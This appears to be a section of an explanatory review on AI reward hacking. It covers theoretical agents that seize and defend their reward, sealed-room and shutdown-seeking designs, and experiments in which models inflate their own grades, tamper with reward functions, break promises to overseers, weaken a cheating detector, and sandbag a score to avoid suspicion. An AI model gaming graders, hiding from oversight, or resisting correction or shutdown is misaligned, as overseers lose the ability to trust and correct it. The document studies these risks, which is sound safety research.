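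A related argument is that hackable rewards could make a system safer. A system that discovers an easy hack early in training has no reason to become more intelligent, so it stops improving before it becomes dangerous. If researchers remove the easy hacks first, the system may have to become very capable before it finds another. Some safety research could therefore make the eventual outcome worse.

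The tendency of agents to hack their reward and then stop harmlessly would be a reliable safeguard only if it worked every time. A system that stalls is useless to its developers, who would probably fix the fault and train another. They have commercial reasons to close easy hacks whether or not safety researchers help them. Repeated attempts would also weed out the systems that stop harmlessly, leaving those that do their task and those that hide the hack.

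For the hack to be harmless, the agent must either stop caring about the future or need very little to protect its reward. The previous section described several ways an agent could stop caring, such as replacing the part of its program that scores plans with a constant. An agent might also edit its beliefs so that it was certain of surviving and saw no reason to defend itself. But if it judges that edit by its present beliefs, it will reject it, just as a realistic agent won't make its utility function constant if that would leave the reward signal unprotected.

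Hiding is a more plausible small defence. Once the agent controls its reward, it can keep doing its assigned work without losing any of that reward, and its owners may have no reason to interfere. But if they plan to replace the machine, a patient agent again has future reward to lose.

Two more recent proposals are meant to make a harmless outcome more likely. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants if this takes few resources and the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. Its main example is an AI that seeks reward, and it argues that refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative system into an adversary. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes training AIs so that any tendency to hack rewards develops into a benign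 kind of reward-seeking, making long-term power-seeking less likely. Both proposals need an AI that is content with what its developers give it, and an agent that wanted a guarantee of maximal reward for a million years would be hard to satisfy.

### What could limit the defence

Each further reduction in risk is worth less than the one before. If a perfect future is worth 100, raising the probability of keeping it from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$ adds

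$$100 \times 9 \times 10^{-7} = 0.00009,$$

or less than a ten-thousandth of one step's reward. An exact maximiser would still do it if it cost nothing. A real planner might not notice so small a difference, and a charge of 0.0001 for the extra energy would be enough to deter even an exact one.

If the program that calculates the reward subtracts that penalty, an agent that takes over the reward can remove the penalty too. The penalty would remain if the designer made it part of the utility function and the agent were realistic, since a realistic agent tries to preserve that function.

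The agent also risks provoking the people it wants to keep out. Suppose that it can stay hidden, with a chance $p$ per step of losing its reward for good, or make one open bid for control. The bid fails with probability $q$, in which case the agent loses all later reward. If the bid succeeds, the reward is safe forever. Staying hidden is worth $V = 1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, by the formula in the previous section, so the bid is worthwhile if

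$$1 + \frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma} > V, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad q < pV.$$

The table gives the highest chance of failure that the agent would accept:

| $\gamma$ | Hidden risk of 1% per step | 0.1% per step | 0.001% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 1.0% |

An agent that is already safe will not risk much to become safer, unless it is extremely patient. This gives some support to satisfying an agent's preferences when they take few resources to satisfy, because a credible promise to leave its reward alone lowers $p$, the risk to that reward. But this limit on risk-taking disappears if the agent is almost certain to win, and Cohen's sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would be.

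Fear of opposition may also make an agent wait instead of giving up. Cohen expects that an agent too weak to take over would avoid doing anything that looked bad, because people would then switch it off. If he is right, people may get no warning from small disasters before a large one, and good behaviour by a weak agent is little evidence of what a stronger one would do.

Uncertainty about untried plans could also limit how far the agent goes. Cohen argues that an agent nearly certain of its reward would hesitate to take its own computer apart, because it has never done so before and something might go wrong. The same caution should deter it from building a fortress that uses all the energy on Earth. He has also worked on a *pessimistic* agent, which keeps several models that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward. If it considers enough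 models, at least one will predict that a radically new plan goes badly, so the agent avoids it. His theoretical version is highly idealised, and he says it has been difficult to put the idea into practice.

Patience has a large effect on all these limits. *The Shutdown Problem* proves a related result for agents that meet a few seemingly innocuous conditions. These agents will often try to cause their shutdown button to be pressed, or to prevent it, even if they must sacrifice something they value, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. A designer might make the agent count only the next hour's reward, since taking over the world in an hour would be hard.

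However, the agent would need a physical clock to know when the hour is over, and it might stop that clock to keep the hour from ending and go on collecting reward that counts. Cohen therefore suggests that designers ask how long the agent would take to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

### One episode in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) present BoMAI, an algorithm that they say would stop seeking arbitrary power given enough experience. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by displaying text to the operator, who asks it questions and rewards the answers. An episode ends when the operator opens the door, and the agent counts only the reward it receives before then.

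If the room is properly sealed, the agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's reward is complete. The agent could persuade the operator to go out and seize a power station, but this would not raise any reward it counts. Cohen adds that sensors could end the episode early if they detected a leak.

In the usual proposal to keep an AI in a box, the person talking to the AI is outside, so the AI could use that person to influence the world and gain reward from the results. Here, the operator is in the room and can act outside only after the agent's reward has stopped.

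The agent can still learn over a long period despite its short horizon. It can use everything it observed in earlier episodes to predict which answers will earn reward in this one, without valuing reward in the next. Cohen stresses that how much of its past an agent learns from is a separate choice from how much of its future it cares about.

The guarantee has several conditions. According to the later paper on BoMAI, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the agent becomes unambitious because it comes to believe that it will get no more reward once the door opens. If it wrongly suspected that somebody would revise the episode's rewards after the operator left, it would have a reason to influence events outside the room, since they would seem to affect its reward. The room must also be sealed, which is an engineering problem that a proof about the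 algorithm cannot solve.

Even if these conditions hold, the result applies only in the limit of long experience and allows a small probability of failure. Before then, the 2021 paper gives only informal reasons to think the agent would be safe, and it acknowledges that they may not convince every reader. It also says that BoMAI is not practical to build, although its general approach could guide the design of practical systems.

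A sealed room makes the agent less useful, because the agent can help the outside world only through what the operator understands and remembers. The agent may also manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen regards this as bad but not disastrous, since the agent has no interest in what the operator does later. A plausible but wrong bridge design could still cause harm outside the room if the bridge were built and collapsed, even though the agent would gain nothing from the collapse.

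### Agents that seek shutdown

BoMAI is meant to be indifferent to what happens after an episode. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. This differs from the agent Martin and colleagues had considered, which preferred death because all its rewards were negative.

They claim three benefits. Developers might be able to train such an AI with reinforcement learning. The AI would avoid some of the dangerous behaviour that many other goals encourage, because it would have no reason to resist being switched off. Developers could also use it as a trip wire by putting the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could pass, so that an unexpected shutdown would alert them to that capability.

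An AI whose goal is to be switched off may try to make people do it. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that their own proposal can overcome it. Critics worry that the AI might not only deceive people but also cause serious harm, since that might be the surest way to be switched off. Any AI whose goal depends on human behaviour may have a reason to manipulate people, but this goal rewards misbehaviour unusually directly because people normally switch off machines that misbehave. Developers could reduce the danger by giving the AI an easier way to reach its goal, though it might then shut down before doing any useful work.

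A further objection is that the AI, to get past a barrier, might write a helper program without the goal of being shut down. Once the AI has reached its goal, it cannot stop the helper, and it had no reason to arrange for the helper to stop by itself. Selection adds to the problem, because copies that shut themselves down disappear and modified copies that keep working remain in use. Users who want a working system also have a reason to remove the shutdown goal.

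The same applies to an agent that counts only the next hour's reward. It might start a program to guard its reward for that hour and leave the program running indefinitely, because stopping it would bring no more reward. A short horizon limits which results the agent aims for, but its actions can still have effects long afterwards. BoMAI's sealed room, rather than its short horizon, blocks most of these effects during an episode.

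How far the AI would go also depends heavily on whether its goal is to be shut down once or to stay shut down. If the goal is to stay shut down, somebody could thwart it by turning the machine back on, so the AI would have a reason to destroy its backups, disable the people who might restart it, or leave a guard behind.

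## Do trained AI systems pursue reward in this way?

The agents in the earlier sections calculate how much reward each plan would bring and choose the plan that brings the most. Developers who train a neural network by reinforcement learning don't build this calculation into it. Instead, the training process computes a reward for the network's actions and uses it to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to its input. This doesn't necessarily produce a system that aims at reward.

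### What a reward does during training

REINFORCE, a simple training method from 1992, adjusts the parameters after each action by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $r$ for the reward, $b$ for a running average of recent rewards and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustment. The last factor is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the action $a$ more likely after the history $h$. The update therefore makes an action more likely if its reward was above the running average and less likely if it was below.

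Suppose a network has a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing A over B, and both actions are equally likely. It chooses A and receives a reward of 1 when the recent average reward is 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the rule raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.57. The training program needs the reward to compute this update, but the network may never receive it as an input. AIXI, by contrast, receives its reward as part of each percept.

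Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training of this kind will generally not produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. The AI may later work out what the button does, but its training has not given it any wish to press it. Pressing it would also train the AI to press buttons instead of tidying. An AI that wants tidy rooms would therefore leave the button alone, for the same reason that a realistic agent protects its utility function.

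Turner argues that selecting networks for earning a lot of reward need not produce reward seekers, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution similarly selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their aim.

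In an example that Langosco and colleagues described in 2022, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Brown and Young studied such behaviour on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features help drive what agents do outside training.

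Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to reach the policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, but he doesn't think trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

### Why training might still favour reward seekers

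Turner's reply to the selection argument is strongest when the grader rewards an answer only if the task was done as intended. In practice, graders make mistakes. If a grader misjudges 5 per cent of answers, a network that always does the task as intended receives an average reward of 0.95, while one that always gives the answer the grader rewards receives 1. Training then favours the second network, although a set of narrow habits that happened to match the grader's mistakes would receive just as much reward.

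Language models raise another difficulty, which Turner said he had not yet analysed. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of text, some of which discusses graders, rewards and reward-seeking AIs. A model can therefore begin reinforcement learning already able to reason about what a grader will reward. Whenever that reasoning leads to a high reward, training makes similar reasoning more likely.

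A system may also be more likely to want reward itself if it plans with a learned estimate of future reward, as an AI modelled on the human brain might. Training corrects the estimate whenever the actual reward differs from it. If the system can see a person reach for a button just before each reward, the estimate will assign value to the button, and the system may try to get hold of it. If the system sees nothing between doing its work and getting the reward, the estimate may assign value to the work instead.

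Even a perfect estimate doesn't show what the system wants. As long as only clean floors bring reward, a cleaning robot that values clean floors makes the same choices as one that values reward. Their choices differ only once they can seize the reward directly. The robot that values clean floors might refuse to try, much as a person might refuse a drug for fear of becoming addicted.

This kind of caution helps less against small deceptions. Every grader misses some faults, so a system will almost inevitably earn some reward for work that only looks good. It can then learn which faults graders notice and which they miss. The system could end up behaving badly whenever nobody will find out, even if reward was never its explicit goal.

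Reward is also only one of several aims that would do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups an AI's possible aims by how they relate to the influence it has once deployed. Fitness-seekers want that influence, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want the influence as a means to some further goal. A third group has a mix of other motives that together produce the same behaviour.

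### The discount factor in training

When an action can affect later rewards, the training program replaces $r$ in the rule above with a discounted sum of the rewards that followed the action. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much a late reward strengthens an early action. Suppose that guarding a power supply reduces reward by 1 unit now but prevents a loss of 2 units ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, guarding raises the discounted sum by 0.81, so training makes it more likely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, guarding lowers the sum by 0.30, so training makes it less likely.

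The discount factor $\gamma$ used in training affects what the network learns to do in situations during training, but it doesn't fix how far ahead the trained network plans. Suppose a grandmaster rewards every chess move immediately, according to how good it is, and the developer sets $\gamma$ to 0. Each move gets credit only for its own reward, but the network that gets the most reward will be one that can look twenty moves ahead. Conversely, training with $\gamma = 0.99$ could produce a simple rule that turns on the heating when the room is cold, without any planning.

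Some agents choose actions by comparing learned estimates of discounted reward. In these agents, $\gamma$ works much more as it does in the theory, because the estimates depend on it. A network trained with REINFORCE doesn't need to contain such estimates, and nothing has to use $\gamma$ after training.

Developers also divide training into episodes, such as one conversation or one coding task, and an action normally gets no credit for reward in later episodes. A system might still want reward in future episodes. As long as the episodes don't affect one another, it will act like a system that wants reward only in the present one, so training doesn't select for either.

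This changes if episodes interact. Suppose one copy of a model earns reward for reporting that another copy cheated. A copy that wants reward for all copies may keep quiet and lose reward in its own episode. Training would then either weaken this wider aim or teach the model to hide it.

After taking over its reward, a system that cared only about the present episode would have nothing left to protect when the episode ended, like the agent in the sealed room. If it instead cared about every copy that shares its parameters, it could have years of reward to defend.

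There is little evidence on this point. In one case, a model had to write instructions for a detector meant to catch models exploiting their graders. It deliberately made the instructions weak, although nobody would use the detector on its current episode. This suggests some concern for later episodes, but researchers had trained the model to exploit its graders, and a single transcript can't establish why it acted as it did.

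### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting examine a simple way for a language model to control its reward in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They first prove when controlling the reward is better than doing the task. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an action $a_w$, available in every state, manipulates the measurement so that the expected observed reward is 1. Actions that only do the task have an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.

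Always manipulating is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value possible. Doing the task for one step and then acting as well as possible is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The first of these values equals $1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the later steps cancel when we subtract the second. Writing $Q^*$ for the value of an action followed by the best possible behaviour,

$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

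for every state $s$, every task action $a$ and every $\gamma$ from 0 up to but not including 1. If honest work earns at most 0.8, one step of it costs at least 0.2, however patient the agent is.

The discount factor doesn't affect the result because the agent can manipulate its reward again at the next step whatever it does now. This assumption also means the agent has nothing to defend against, since nobody can repair the measurement or switch the agent off. The proof therefore shows that an optimal agent would take control of its reward, but not whether it would protect that control.

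In the experiment, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions:

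| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

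Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so about 0.37 came from tying the reward to the grade. On film reviews and arithmetic, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative. In the Selfgrade condition, it was about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

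The differences between tasks are hard to interpret. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because honest work then seems less likely to earn reward. But high accuracy also limits how large inflation can be. A model that gets 80 per cent of its answers right can't show inflation above 0.2, even if it always gives itself a perfect grade. With ROUGE, even a careful judge might give a decent summary a much higher grade than its overlap score.

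The experiment shows that the models learned to inflate their scores, but not that they preferred reward. In the Selfgrade condition, a high grade brings a high reward, and REINFORCE makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely. The model could therefore learn to write "1" after every answer without representing that its grade is its reward. Its accuracy could also be low without it choosing reward over the task, because nothing in that condition rewarded correct answers.

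To find out whether the models wanted reward, researchers would have to change what the models believed about how to get it. A model that wanted reward should stop giving itself high grades if it came to believe that low grades led to more reward, whereas a model with a fixed habit should keep giving itself high grades. Africa and Ting did not test this. They note that their models were small, and that more capable models might resist inflating their grades or inflate them more subtly.

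### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experiment by the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI did change such beliefs (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The researchers made two copies of each model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one kind of behaviour and a company leadership that wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, its beliefs about reward are affecting what it does.

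If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test and given the answer the testers seemed to want. The grader's preference also had to conflict with someone else's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

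They then tested saved copies, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its work only by using it. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
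|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before seeing any documents. Its behaviour changed mainly when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, had a similar result.

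Sensitivity to the grader also grew during training when the choice was only about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the effect rose from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties, but changed much less when it was not. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none could adequately explain the result.

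A similar effect appeared in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5.

This is much better evidence of reward seeking than inflated grades, because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. It still doesn't show the kind of agent that Turner doubted would arise. The late checkpoint broke its promise to finish its task, so it never had to choose between finishing the task and receiving a reward. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that seeks a high reward only as a means to something else, such as stopping developers from changing its goals.

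Their method depends on the model believing the documents and recalling them at the right moment, which it often failed to do in some tasks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests inserting the belief directly into the model's written reasoning instead, which would take fewer resources but would not work for reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

### Taking over the reward

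Evidence that AI systems take control of their grader is much weaker than evidence that they do what it rewards. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still relies on a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment without being trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 per cent of trials, but further training to be harmless or to stop exploiting the earlier environments did not eliminate the behaviour.

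The review points out that this sequence of environments was artificial. The experiment shows that models can tamper with their reward, but not whether they would after ordinary training. The low rate of tampering fits Turner's view, though it could also be because the models rarely thought of doing it.

More recent incidents mostly involve models that try to discover how a test works. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. They also report that some checkpoints from the o3 run often searched for and read the program that graded them.

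In another case that Højmark and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is the closest example to an agent giving up some reward to protect the rest. But the model may have expected to lose the whole score if somebody noticed. If so, caring about a single episode would be enough to explain its behaviour.

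### What would the system want afterwards?

These experiments and incidents concern whether a system pursues or manipulates its reward. None tests what the system would want once it controlled its reward. Africa and Ting's models came closest to such control, but each training update used only the reward from that round, so training gave them no reason to protect their reward in later rounds. They also had no action that could have protected it.

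A direct test would give a model lasting control of its reward and then let it choose whether to keep that control, with the choice having no effect on its present reward. Researchers could vary how far in the future the model would lose control, to see how far ahead it looks. They could also offer to replace the model with another program that would keep the reward at its maximum, which a survival agent would refuse.

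The test would also have to distinguish models that want reward for its own sake from those that want it as a means to something else. If a model sought high rewards only to keep developers from changing its goals, it might stop caring about reward as soon as it controlled the training process. It would then pursue the goals it had been protecting, and the calculations about an agent guarding a perfect reward would no longer apply.

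Many deployed systems receive no reward because their developers have stopped training them. A reward seeker might then keep acting as if it were being graded, or look for something else that resembled reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that seeking reward may make no sense to such a system once it is deployed, and that reflecting on this could lead it to new, more ambitious goals that are hard to predict.
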